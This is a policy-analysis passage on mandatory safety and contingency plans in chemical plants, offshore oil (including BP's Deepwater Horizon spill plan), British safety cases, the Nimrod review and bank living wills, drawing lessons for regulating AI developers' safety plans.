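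King and Lenox think a voluntary code may also need an outsider with the power to punish. They contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that sets safety standards for American nuclear plants. The institute twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the federal nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, whose research they cite, credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents and calls the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and they faced less competition. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they compete intensely.

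### The federal programme

Congress required accident planning in 1990 by adding section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the detailed rule in 1996, and plants had to submit their first plans by June 1999. The rule applies to any site with more than a set amount of a listed substance, such as 2,500 pounds of chlorine. It therefore covers water treatment plants and refrigerated warehouses as well as chemical factories and refineries.

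Each plant begins with a hazard assessment, which must include a worst-case scenario. The rule fixes most of the scenario's assumptions. For a toxic gas, the plant must assume that the largest vessel releases its entire contents within ten minutes, in weather that keeps the gas concentrated. It may take into account passive protection, such as a wall around the tank, but not equipment that has to switch on, such as a water spray. The plant then calculates how far the gas could travel at a dangerous concentration and how many people live within that distance. Most plants must also describe a more likely accident, for which they can take both kinds of protection into account. They also list their accidents from the previous five years.

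When the rule sets the assumptions, a company can't choose to plan only for a minor accident. A similar rule for AI could require a developer to estimate how much harm a model could do if its filters failed.

The remaining duties depend on which of three tiers a process belongs to. One plant can have processes in different tiers.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which processes | A worst-case release would not reach the public, and there has been no accident with serious effects off site in five years | Those in neither of the other tiers | Others that fall under the federal workplace rule on chemical hazards or belong to certain high-risk industries |
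| Prevention programme | Almost no additional duties | A basic programme, including a hazard review, operating procedures, training and maintenance | A fuller programme, including a detailed hazard analysis at least every five years and a check before any significant change to the process |
| Emergency response | Coordination with local emergency services | The plant's own response plan, or coordination with local services if they will respond | The same as Program 2 |

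A plant must update its plan and send it to the EPA at least every five years, or sooner after some changes, such as starting to use another listed substance. The EPA can inspect the plant and penalise violations, but it does not have to approve the plan before the plant operates.

The programme covers only the substances on its list. In April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate, and the explosion killed 15 people. The depot had submitted a plan for its ammonia, which is on the list, but ammonium nitrate is not on it. A law that lists specific AI risks could miss new ones in the same way, unless it also requires developers to look for risks that aren't on the list, as the EU's code does.

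It is hard to measure whether the programme has reduced accidents, because it applied to covered plants throughout the country at the same time. Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* summarises an analysis by Paul Kleindorfer of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 plants. He found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from the local community all affected accident rates, but this does not isolate the effect of the plans. One participant at the conference where he presented the work guessed that managers spend a total of close to 100,000 hours a year on the paperwork, which would be less than seven hours per plant. A plan that works also needs equipment and training.

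### State laws that required pollution plans

The evidence is better on mandatory plans to reduce pollution. In the 1990s, 14 states began requiring plants to review their production processes and set their own goals for reducing toxic chemicals. Some of these laws, including Massachusetts's, required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes in releases rather than levels, because plants in states that passed planning laws already released less before the laws took effect. Plants under the laws reduced their releases by more than other plants did. Coglianese and Nash give the additional reduction as nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants. Plants under the laws were also more likely to cut pollution at its source, for example by using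 less of a toxic chemical instead of treating the waste.

This is some of the strongest evidence for a planning mandate, because it compares plants under a mandate with plants that had none. The nursing home studies could compare only facilities under the same rule. The evidence also suggests that a mandate can help even if it doesn't require a company to follow its plan, as long as the company finds measures that save it money while planning.

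Bennear measured total pounds released, so a large cut in a mild chemical could hide a small increase in a very dangerous one. The plants also report their own data, and they have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, describe research suggesting that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts may come from plants that dropped below these thresholds and stopped reporting. Some of that distortion would affect plants in every state, so it does not mean that 40% of Bennear's effect is false. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

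The benefits may also shrink over time, because managers are likely to find the cheapest savings first. Several participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make large investments, and thought this would take a specific technical requirement or a strict performance standard. An AI safeguard that delays a profitable release is more like one of these large investments than a cheap saving.

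### Four changes of direction

The history of the Risk Management Program since 2017 shows that legal duties can be as unstable as voluntary promises. The table draws on the EPA's account and a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026).

| Year | What the EPA did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Added duties on accident prevention, emergency response and public information | The agency paused key provisions, and most never took effect |
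| 2019 | Removed or weakened some of the 2017 duties | The weaker rule lasted until 2024 |
| 2024 | Restored many of the 2017 duties | The agency announced in March 2025 that it was reconsidering them |
| 2026 | Proposed in February to remove or weaken many of the 2024 duties | In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of the year |

The EPA issued the 2017 rule in the last days of the Obama administration. The Trump administration reversed much of it, the Biden administration restored much of it, and the second Trump administration now wants to reverse it again. Plants had until 2027 to comply with most of the 2024 duties, so many of them may disappear before they apply. In that case, a company that prepared early would have wasted some money it could have saved by waiting.

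The basic duties from 1996 have stayed in place throughout. The disputes are about additions that would let other people check a company's choices or make it consider more expensive options. *EPA Proposes Rollback of Chemical Accident Prevention Rules* (Mills and Brogdon, 2026) lists independent audits, public information, employee participation and the analysis of safer technology among the duties that the latest proposal would cut back. The technology analysis makes a plant consider whether it could use a less dangerous chemical or process.

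The EPA says it wants to reduce costs and avoid duplicating the federal workplace rule, according to *EPA Proposes to Amend Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an article from AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists. The agency also argues that removing unnecessary burdens would improve safety. Duplication is a reasonable concern for Program 3 processes, many of which fall under both rules. But a rule designed to protect workers may not give nearby residents the information they need.

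Congress left these details to the agency, and an agency can usually remove what it has added. A new administration could weaken the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for AI safety plans in the same way, because an Under Secretary would set them. Duties in the law itself, such as the bill's annual audits, would be harder to remove.

### Who may read the worst-case scenario

The Clean Air Act made the plans public, and before the first deadline in 1999 the EPA intended to put them online, including the worst-case scenarios. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that terrorists could search a national database for the plants where an attack would kill the most people. Environmental and community groups replied that people living near a plant had a right to know the danger, that secrecy would not reduce it, and that publicity would push companies to do so.

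Congress passed a compromise in August 1999. It exempted the scenarios from freedom of information requests for a year and required the government to weigh the risk of terrorism against the benefits of public access. It also required most plants to hold a public meeting about their scenarios.

The rules that followed in 2000 let anyone read the scenarios and take notes in federal reading rooms, but not photocopy them. Readers can normally see the scenarios for up to ten plants a month, plus those near where they live or work. Government officials can see all of them for official purposes. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the EPA also took other information from the plans off its website.

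The compromise relies on the fact that a resident needs to know about only one or two nearby plants, while an attacker choosing a target benefits from comparing thousands. But journalists and researchers also need to compare plants, and the limits make that much harder. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because companies had to report their toxic releases publicly, and they write that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

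The argument has continued over later rules. The 2024 rule gave people living near a plant more access to information about its hazards, and the 2026 proposal would limit what is available, according to Emerson, Rice and colleagues (2026).

AI developers face a similar problem, because a detailed account of how a model could help build a weapon, or how the company protects the model's weights, might be useful to an attacker. Under the EU's code, officials see the full plan even if the public does not, but California's officials may know little more about it than the public does.

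## Safety plans in offshore oil and gas

In October 2010 the United States made an entire voluntary safety code for the oil industry compulsory. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, had written the code, called Recommended Practice 75. Six months earlier, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico had killed 11 workers and started one of the largest oil spills in history. BP, which operated the well, already had a spill response plan that federal law required and a federal regulator had approved. The methods in that plan removed only a small share of the oil.

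### A voluntary code becomes law

The institute developed Recommended Practice 75 in 1994. A company that follows it runs a safety and environmental management system, or SEMS, which covers accident prevention and emergency response. The code calls for a hazard analysis, for example, but the company decides what the hazards are and how to control them.

Adoption was high at first and then seems to have fallen. In 1998, operators responsible for 98% of production in federal waters reported having a SEMS, but by 2006 the figure was about 60%, according to the final rule, BOEMRE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010). (BOEMRE was the offshore regulator, called the Minerals Management Service until that June.) In 2009, 54% of operators had a SEMS, and some of those programmes left out parts of the code. The 2009 figure is not directly comparable with the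 earlier ones because it counts companies, not production. The agency also said that every high-activity operator had a programme, which is hard to reconcile with a fall to 60% of production. Some of the fall may reflect who answered the survey.

In June 2009, before the disaster, the agency had proposed requiring only four elements of the code: hazard analysis, control of changes, operating procedures and equipment maintenance. Most commenters wanted the whole programme to stay voluntary. They argued that the industry had an excellent safety record and that a mandate would prevent no more accidents than a voluntary programme. Many pointed out that the agency had judged the voluntary programme to be working well as recently as 2003.

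BOEMRE replied that only a mandate would reach every operator. It had also reviewed 33 accident investigations, 1,443 incident analyses and 3,132 violation notices, and found that most of the accidents and violations involved human factors, not equipment failure. Those records show that the industry had the kind of problem a management system is meant to fix. Comparing accidents at operators with and without a SEMS would have been a better test of whether the system fixes that problem.

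Companies that already followed the full code complained instead that they would have to rewrite working programmes to fit the agency's version of the four elements. The final rule addressed much of this complaint by adopting all 13 sections of the code, although it added some duties.

| Stage | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Copied from the code in 2010 | Hazard analysis, control of changes, operating procedures, safe work practices, training, equipment maintenance, checks before start-up, emergency response, accident investigation, audits and records |
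| Added in 2010 | Safety analysis of individual jobs, checks on contractors, audit documents and yearly safety data sent to the regulator |
| Added in 2013 | Authority for workers to stop dangerous jobs, a named person with final authority over work, a plan for employee participation, a way to report unsafe conditions to the regulator, and accredited outside auditors |

The agency estimated that running a SEMS would cost about $80,000 a year for a low-activity operator and $1.67 million for a high-activity one. It expected high-activity operators to have no start-up costs because they all had programmes already.

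BP was one of the largest operators in the Gulf, so by the agency's account it must already have had a SEMS when its well blew out, and the mandate would not have given it a new programme. For such a company, the main change was that a regulator could now see its audits and punish it for ignoring its own system, with penalties from a violation notice to losing the right to operate offshore. An operator that reported its own faults with a schedule for fixing them could hope for leniency, which gave it some reason to audit itself honestly.

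### Auditors and the power to stop work

Under the 2010 rule, an operator could use its own qualified staff as auditors. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which took over as safety regulator in 2011, ended this option in its 2013 revision, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*. An accredited outside firm must now run each audit. The leader of the audit team cannot be affiliated with the operator, but the other members can be the operator's employees, according to Mondaq's *BSEE Issues Revised Regulations for Safety and Environmental Management Systems*. These employees know the equipment, though they may hesitate to criticise their own managers.

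The revision also gave workers more power. BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet* describes guidelines that let them report possible violations and dangers directly to the regulator. The stop-work rule goes further by letting someone who sees a danger act on it without waiting for a manager or official to read a report.

Operators had to have a SEMS programme in place by November 2011 and submit their first audits by November 2013, according to BSEE. In 2023 a National Academies committee concluded that offshore safety in the Gulf had improved since the disaster, but unevenly. The improvement can't be credited to SEMS alone, because the rule applied to every operator at once and the government tightened its drilling rules in the same period.

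Copying an industry code also limits the rules to what companies were able to agree on, and the same would be true for AI. The National Academies observe that offshore regulators often add requirements to industry standards, because companies reach consensus by a different process from the one the law sets for public rules.

### BP's approved spill plan

Offshore operators must also have a plan for cleaning up oil after an accident. BP's 582-page *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) covered its operations across the Gulf of Mexico, and BP had last revised it in June 2009, ten months before the blowout. As The Christian Science Monitor's *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus* reports, the plan named walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals as sensitive local wildlife, although none of them lives near the Gulf. Its listed experts included a professor who had died in 2005.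 The phone numbers for several other specialists were wrong, and those for two offices that rescue stranded marine mammals no longer worked.

Other companies' plans were much the same. Henry Waxman, chair of the House energy committee, compared the plans of five major oil companies in his *Opening Statement of Rep. Henry A. Waxman* (2010). One consulting firm, the Response Group, had written all five, and four discussed walruses. BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron and ConocoPhillips used the same sentence to describe how they would stop a blowout on the seabed, promising to activate the plan and "assemble a team of technical experts". Shell had a separate plan for regaining control of a well, but it relied on methods that had already failed at BP's well.

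Ed Markey, who chaired the hearing, put the overlap at 90% (*Markey Holds Hearing with Top Oil CEOs*, Markey's office, 2010). The Minerals Management Service had approved all of these plans, the Press Herald reports. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Rex Tillerson, called the walrus provisions "an embarrassment". He also argued that his company's attention to risk would have prevented the blowout. That may be true, but it is no defence of a plan for responding to one.

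Some of the overlap was reasonable. All five companies relied on the same clean-up contractor and the same store of chemical dispersant in Mississippi. Sharing emergency equipment is cheaper than each company buying its own, and it works as long as two companies don't need it at once. The shared text is harder to defend, because a company that had thought about its own wells would probably have written something different.

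The wildlife errors got most of the attention, but the plan's figures for collecting oil mattered more. The *Deepwater Horizon ISPR Final Report*, a review of preparedness for the Coast Guard, makes it possible to compare them with what happened:

| | Barrels of oil a day |
|---|---|
| Worst blowout in BP's regional plan | 250,000 |
| Worst blowout BP expected from this particular well | 162,000 |
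| Capacity of the skimmers listed in the plan | About 492,000 |
| Estimated initial release | About 60,000 |

BP's plan listed enough skimming capacity to collect eight times as much oil as was escaping. Skimmers removed about 3% of the oil. At 60,000 barrels a day, that would be roughly 1,800 barrels a day, less than half of 1% of the listed capacity. A five-mile exclusion zone around the well kept skimmers away from the thickest oil. The listed capacity was also unrealistic by the plan's own figures, because skimmers running at that rate would have filled all the offshore storage in the plan in about 15 hours unless other vessels kept emptying it.

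The reviewers nevertheless concluded that BP's arrangements met federal regulations. The rules required BP to estimate its worst possible spill and hire enough contractors to deal with it, but not to plan how to cap a well on the seabed. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) quotes the staff of the presidential commission on the spill, who found that BP had no tested way of stopping a deepwater blowout apart from drilling a relief well, which takes months. The most successful measure, a set of devices that engineers designed and installed after the blowout began, captured about 17% of the oil.

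Officials had several chances to notice the problems. The plan gave no calculation to support its figure of 250,000 barrels a day, and the regulator approved it anyway. The Coast Guard, which would direct the response to a spill, had the right to comment on companies' plans but had not reviewed any in the Gulf in recent years. Many of its staff, including some in senior positions during the response, had never seen BP's plan. The government's own plan for the area assumed that a blowout would release only 10,000 to 20,000 barrels a day, far below the figures in the companies' plans.

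### Fantasy documents

Lee Clarke, a sociologist at Rutgers University, had described plans like these eleven years earlier in his book *Mission Improbable*. He calls them fantasy documents, plans that promise more than anyone can deliver and exist mainly to reassure people. In *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf*, he traces the idea to his research on the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill in Alaska. He found that the town of Valdez had a plan for nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill.

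The oil industry did have a spill plan for the area, and Clarke uses its estimates as an example. Out of every 4,000 barrels spilled, the plan assumed that 400 would evaporate or weather away, skimmers would collect 1,000 and another 1,000 would disperse. The remaining 1,600 would reach the shore, where crews would recover all but 100. Clarke says none of these assumptions came from experience with real spills. The planners had applied what works for a small spill in sheltered water to a huge one at sea.

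Clarke thinks regulators accept such plans because admitting that they wouldn't work is politically impossible. He told Grist (2010) that there is no effective response to a large spill on the open ocean, and that no official or executive could say so in public and still defend the drilling. After he spoke on the subject to regulators and industry staff, a man quietly agreed with him but said they "kind of have to pretend" a response is possible.

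BP's plan fits most of this description. While the oil was still flowing, Clarke predicted that the clean-up would fail, even by the generous standard of recovering 20% of the oil. Skimming recovered 3%. Including the 17% captured at the well would bring the total to exactly 20%, but that oil never reached open water, and the devices that captured it were not in the plan. Clarke also guessed, admitting he did not yet have the details, that the companies had assumed shallow-water methods would work at great depth. The commission staff's finding that BP had no tested method is consistent with that guess.

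Clarke's idea of a fantasy document fits BP's plan less well in one respect. Clarke says such documents cannot guide a response when people need them to, but the Coast Guard's reviewers describe BP's plan as the basis for the response, and the plan's contracts gave BP clean-up crews and equipment to call on from the start. A plan can exaggerate what it will achieve and still help get people and boats to the right place.

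Clarke's idea also distinguishes a plan's careless errors from its unproven claims about what a cleanup could achieve, a difference that attention to the walruses tends to obscure. A careful editor could have removed the animals and corrected the phone numbers in a week. The plan would have looked much more competent, but it would still have claimed that skimmers could collect 492,000 barrels a day. An official who checks a plan for completeness and accuracy will find the careless errors. To find the unproven claims, someone has to ask whether the method has ever worked on this scale, and preferably test it.

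Clarke does not think every industry's plans are fantasies. He told Grist that chemical companies generally plan well and that airlines are first rate, partly because pilots can report dangers anonymously without fear of punishment. Airlines also learn from frequent minor incidents. AI developers have some experience of blocking users and withdrawing models, so they can base their plans for those steps on evidence. They have almost no experience of recovering stolen model weights, so a confident plan for that deserves much more suspicion.

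### The British safety case

Britain had responded to its own offshore disaster by requiring operators to show that their platforms were safe. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. The night shift had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. He found that the platform's system of work permits, which should have prevented this mistake, had broken down in daily use, and that a government inspection shortly before the disaster had been too superficial to reveal such problems.

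Cullen's report, published in November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. The most important called for a safety case, a written argument, supported by evidence, that an installation is safe enough to operate. Regulations passed in 1992 made safety cases compulsory. The operator must identify everything that could cause a major accident, and show how it controls each risk and that its management can keep those controls working. It may not operate until the regulator has accepted the case, and it must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. The government also moved responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which promoted oil production, to the Health and Safety Executive. The United States made a similar separation after Deepwater Horizon, because the Minerals Management Service had both collected oil revenue and regulated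 safety.

American regulators also approved BP's spill plan in advance, but the two systems apply different standards. A British operator must show that its risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Suppose a fire wall would cut the yearly chance of a fire that kills all 50 people on a platform from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Over 20 years, the wall would save an average of 0.9 lives. If the regulator values each life saved at £2 million, the benefit is £1.8 million. Under the British standard, the operator would probably have to build the wall even if it cost £3 million, because that is not grossly more than the benefit. A simple cost-benefit test would reject it. The law does not set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly more than the benefit, so the operator and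 regulator can still disagree about which measures are required.

This test would also require the worthwhile filter that a developer could leave out under the FRONTIER Act, which compares total benefits and risks. An operator in the North Sea can't use the value of the oil to excuse a missing fire wall.

Evidence that safety cases prevent accidents is suggestive at best. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon reported in 2011 that, from 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. It recommended that the United States move towards the North Sea approach. But the European figure includes Norway, which regulates offshore safety differently from Britain, and most deaths at work come from falls, vehicles and machinery, not from the rare catastrophes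 that safety cases are mainly meant to prevent.

Every installation in Britain came under the rules in the same few years, so researchers have no comparison group there. An accepted safety case also does not guarantee good maintenance. The Health and Safety Executive inspected nearly 100 installations between 2004 and 2007 and found equipment vital to safety in poor condition on many of them, even though all of them needed an accepted safety case to operate.

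### The Nimrod Review

The most damaging criticism of safety cases came from military aviation. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a type of patrol aircraft in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence the year before.

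In the *Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that probably destroyed the aircraft. The people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and had treated the work as paperwork. They left about 40% of the hazards they listed unresolved. Haddon-Cave thought many other safety cases had similar faults. They were too long, consultants wrote them with little help from the people who operated the equipment, and auditors checked the process rather than the content. Much of this could also describe the five oil companies' spill plans.

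Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has a more basic objection. People who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and she would rather they look for ways it could fail. Even an honest and well-funded team would have this problem, and it is relevant to proposals that AI developers write safety cases for their models.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod's failed because nobody independent could reject it. The Ministry of Defence owned the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and judged the result, whereas an oil company has to satisfy an outside regulator. The government created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would stop assuming the equipment was safe. He also wanted them to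 be short, readable and written by the people who run the equipment.

His remedy for bad authorship seems sound, but independence is not enough. The Minerals Management Service was independent of the oil companies, yet it approved four spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico that discussed walruses, which do not live there. A regulator also needs staff who can judge the quality of a plan's argument regardless of its length, and it must be willing to send bad plans back, as some bank regulators have done.

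## Resolution plans at large banks

In April 2016 American regulators rejected the resolution plans, or living wills, of five of the country's eight largest banks and gave them until October to fix the problems. A resolution plan explains how a bank could go bankrupt without a public rescue or serious damage to the rest of the financial system.

No law required such plans before the financial crisis of 2008. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that year, and its lack of preparation for bankruptcy contributed to the disruption that followed, according to *Resolution Plan Assessment Framework and Firm Determinations (2016)* by the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The government could either let an unprepared bank go bankrupt or support it with public money. Congress wanted a better option, so section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires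 the largest banks to write living wills. The Federal Reserve, which is the central bank, and the FDIC, which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, judge these plans.

### What the bank has to plan

The duty originally covered banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. The eight largest American banks file every two years, and most others file every three. A bank's board must approve the plan before the bank files it.

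The current rule, eCFR's *Resolution Plans* (2019), lets the bank choose its strategy but sets two assumptions. The bank may not count on extraordinary government support, and it must allow for failing in a severe recession, just as a chemical plant must plan for more than a mild emergency.

Under a common strategy, only the parent company files for bankruptcy. It first passes money to its subsidiaries, such as the bank that holds the deposits, so that they can stay open while the parent's shareholders and bondholders take the losses. This works only if the parent files early enough. Suppose a group has $100 billion in cash, is losing $10 billion a day and would need $60 billion to keep its subsidiaries running after the filing. Its directors have four days to act. If they have underestimated the need and it is $80 billion, they have only two. Regulators therefore look closely at how a bank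 estimates its cash needs, where it keeps the cash and what would trigger the decision to file.

A failing bank doesn't have to follow its resolution plan, whereas SB 53 requires an AI developer to follow its safety plan. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies*, the resolution plan does not bind a bankruptcy court or receiver, and nobody can sue based on it. Most of the plan's value comes from the changes a bank makes before any failure.

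Each living will has a public section and a confidential one, which contains most of the detail. The public section names the main subsidiaries and businesses, summarises the bank's finances and outlines the strategy, including who might buy parts of the bank. Some secrecy is justified because an estimate of how quickly a bank would run out of cash could frighten its depositors into withdrawing their money. The Federal Reserve also published its 2016 feedback letters, but American Banker's *Cheat Sheet* notes that regulators blacked out much of their criticism of Bank of New York Mellon's cash planning. Outsiders could see that the plan had failed and roughly why, but could not check the regulators' reasoning.

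### From a weak plan to a forced sale

A bank can keep operating while regulators review its plan, whereas a British oil platform can't operate until regulators accept its safety case. The two agencies that review a bank's plan normally have 12 months to respond. They call a weakness a "deficiency" if both agree that it could make the plan unworkable. The bank can wait until its next plan to fix a less serious "shortcoming".

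A bank with a deficiency in its plan normally has 90 days to submit a revised one. If the revision is late or inadequate, the agencies can make the bank hold more capital or cash, or limit its growth and activities, until it fixes the problem. If the bank still hasn't fixed it after two years, the agencies can order it to sell assets or businesses. They can impose these penalties before anything has gone wrong and without showing that the bank broke a promise.

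### The 2016 rejections

The two agencies took almost four years to reject a plan together. They found large gaps in the first plans, which the banks filed in July 2012, and sent more detailed instructions. After the second round, the FDIC alone judged that none of the eleven banks then in the top group, which included foreign banks, had a credible plan. The agencies jointly criticised the plans' unrealistic or poorly supported assumptions about how customers, investors and regulators would behave in a crisis. They told the banks what to fix by July 2015 and warned that they might use their legal powers if the next plans did not show clear progress.

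For the third round, each agency had one set of teams that studied individual banks and another that studied a single issue, such as cash, across all of them. They reached these conclusions:

| Bank | Decision in April 2016 | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | Both agencies rejected the plan | Cash estimates; triggers for filing |
| Bank of New York Mellon | Both rejected it | Services shared between subsidiaries; doubtful assumptions; slow progress in simplifying its structure |
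| JPMorgan Chase | Both rejected it | Cash estimates; structure and options for selling businesses; winding down its trading; triggers for filing |
| State Street | Both rejected it | Shared services; structure; capital and cash estimates |
| Wells Fargo | Both rejected it | Material errors; shared services; structure |
| Goldman Sachs | Only the FDIC rejected it | Derivatives; cash estimates |
| Morgan Stanley | Only the Federal Reserve rejected it | Its supply of cash for a failure |
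| Citigroup | Neither rejected it | Shortcomings, especially in its triggers |

The agencies told each bank what to fix. JPMorgan Chase, for example, had to build a better model of its cash needs, link its directors' decisions to that model, name potential buyers for its businesses and estimate the cost of winding down its derivatives. An inspector who only checked that the plan had a section on each subject would not have found these problems.

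Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley avoided the October deadline because the agencies disagreed about how serious their weaknesses were. Requiring both agencies to agree protects a bank from one regulator's mistake, but it lets a bank keep a plan that one agency considers unworkable. In 2024 only the FDIC thought a weakness in Citigroup's plan was serious enough to be a deficiency, so the weakness again counted as a shortcoming.

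Four of the five banks fixed their deficiencies on time, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). The fifth, Wells Fargo, had fixed the poor quality control behind the errors in its plan, but not the problems with its shared services or legal structure. The agencies barred it from setting up international banking entities or buying non-bank companies. They also warned that they would cap its non-bank and broker-dealer assets if its next attempt failed.

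Wells Fargo submitted another revision in March 2017. The agencies accepted it and lifted the restrictions in April, just over four months after imposing them, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017). This is good evidence that such penalties can make a company improve its plan, but it is less clear that the banks have become easier to close safely.

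### Did the banks change?

In their 2016 report, the agencies list changes that might help if a bank failed. All eight banks had signed an agreement that temporarily stops trading partners from cancelling certain derivatives contracts. Many had also issued long-term debt that could absorb losses, and had changed contracts so that suppliers would keep working during a bankruptcy. The banks were slower to simplify their structures, and many had only developed proposals for doing so. The regulators were describing their own programme and had no comparison group. Other rules also encouraged these changes. For example, the Federal Reserve had already proposed a separate requirement for long-term debt.

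Nicola Cetorelli and James Traina provide more independent evidence in *Resolving "Too Big to Fail"*, a 2018 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They compared each bank that had to write a living will with a weighted mix of exempt banks that had followed a similar path before the rule. They estimate that the rule raised a covered bank's cost of capital by 0.22 percentage points a year, or $2.2 billion on every $1 trillion of funding.

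Cetorelli and Traina interpret this increase as a sign that investors had become less confident of a government rescue and so wanted a higher return. If so, the banks' extra cost is partly the loss of a public subsidy. But other new rules also applied mainly to the largest banks in those years, and the method may not fully separate their effects. The study also measures what investors expected, not whether a bank's plan would work.

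Banks made some changes after particular criticisms in later reviews. In 2019, the agencies found no deficiencies but said six of the eight banks might not reliably produce the data they would need in a crisis, according to regreport.info's *Fed, FDIC announce 2019 ‘living will’ results* (2019). In 2024, they found weaknesses in planning for derivatives at Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase. Citigroup then developed a new financial forecasting system, Banking Dive reports.

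The latest review found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the plans of the eight banks or of 56 foreign banks, according to the Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026). That could mean that the plans have improved, that the reviewers have become more lenient, or both. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because they can't read the confidential sections.

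Critics also complain that the plans are too long. Some run to tens of thousands of pages, according to *Bank resolution planning should promote preparedness, not paperwork*, an opinion piece in American Banker. Officials who have a weekend to deal with a failing bank cannot read that much. Rehearsals might show which pages matter. But the rule only requires banks to describe any exercises they have held, whereas American hospitals must hold two a year. None of the eight banks has failed since the requirement began, so none of their plans has been fully tested.

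### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after depositors tried to withdraw money faster than it could raise cash. It had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, and its parent company was below the $250 billion threshold for a living will. The original $50 billion threshold would have covered the parent. First Republic Bank failed on 1 May. It had no parent holding company, as American Banker's *The FDIC's resolution plan for failed megabanks is an empty promise* points out, so the living-will requirement in section 165(d) would not have applied to it at either threshold.

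Both banks did have to write a plan under a separate FDIC rule from 2012. This rule covers how the FDIC would take over the insured bank, not how the bank's parent would go through bankruptcy. *Resolution and Recovery Planning*, an article from the consulting firm Treliant, reports that both had filed plans a few months before they failed, but that the FDIC had not fully assessed the plans. Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, had not yet filed one.

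When Silicon Valley Bank and Signature failed, the Treasury Secretary invoked an emergency exception for risks to the whole financial system, according to GAO's *Federal Agency Efforts to Identify and Mitigate Systemic Risk* (2025). This let the FDIC protect every depositor, including those with more than the insured limit of $250,000. A living will is not allowed to assume this kind of support. The FDIC sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase on the day it failed.

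According to ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC Readiness to Resolve Large Regional Banks*, a report by the FDIC's own inspector general, found that the agency did not have all the staff and technology it needed, had not coordinated its divisions well enough, and fell short of best practice in planning, training and exercises. The speed of the failures made these weaknesses worse.

The FDIC was much better placed to judge JPMorgan Chase's plan in 2016 than Silicon Valley Bank's in 2023. By 2016 the FDIC and the Federal Reserve had studied several rounds of plans from the same large banks, and they could tell JPMorgan Chase which model to fix. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the FDIC had held its plan for about three months and had not finished its first review. A finished review might not have saved the bank from such a fast run, but it could have shown the FDIC what the plan was missing.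 The power to reject a plan is of little use to a regulator without enough qualified people to read it, and AI regulators would have the same problem.

The American Banker opinion piece on paperwork suggests that the FDIC may have collected too much information. This is consistent with a staff shortage, because shorter plans need fewer reviewers. The plans may also have recommended the wrong strategy. Travis Hill, then the FDIC's acting chairman, said that the rule strongly favoured a "bridge bank", a temporary bank that the FDIC runs until it finds a buyer. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature kept losing deposits and value after the FDIC moved them into bridge banks, an outcome Hill considers generally costly and undesirable.

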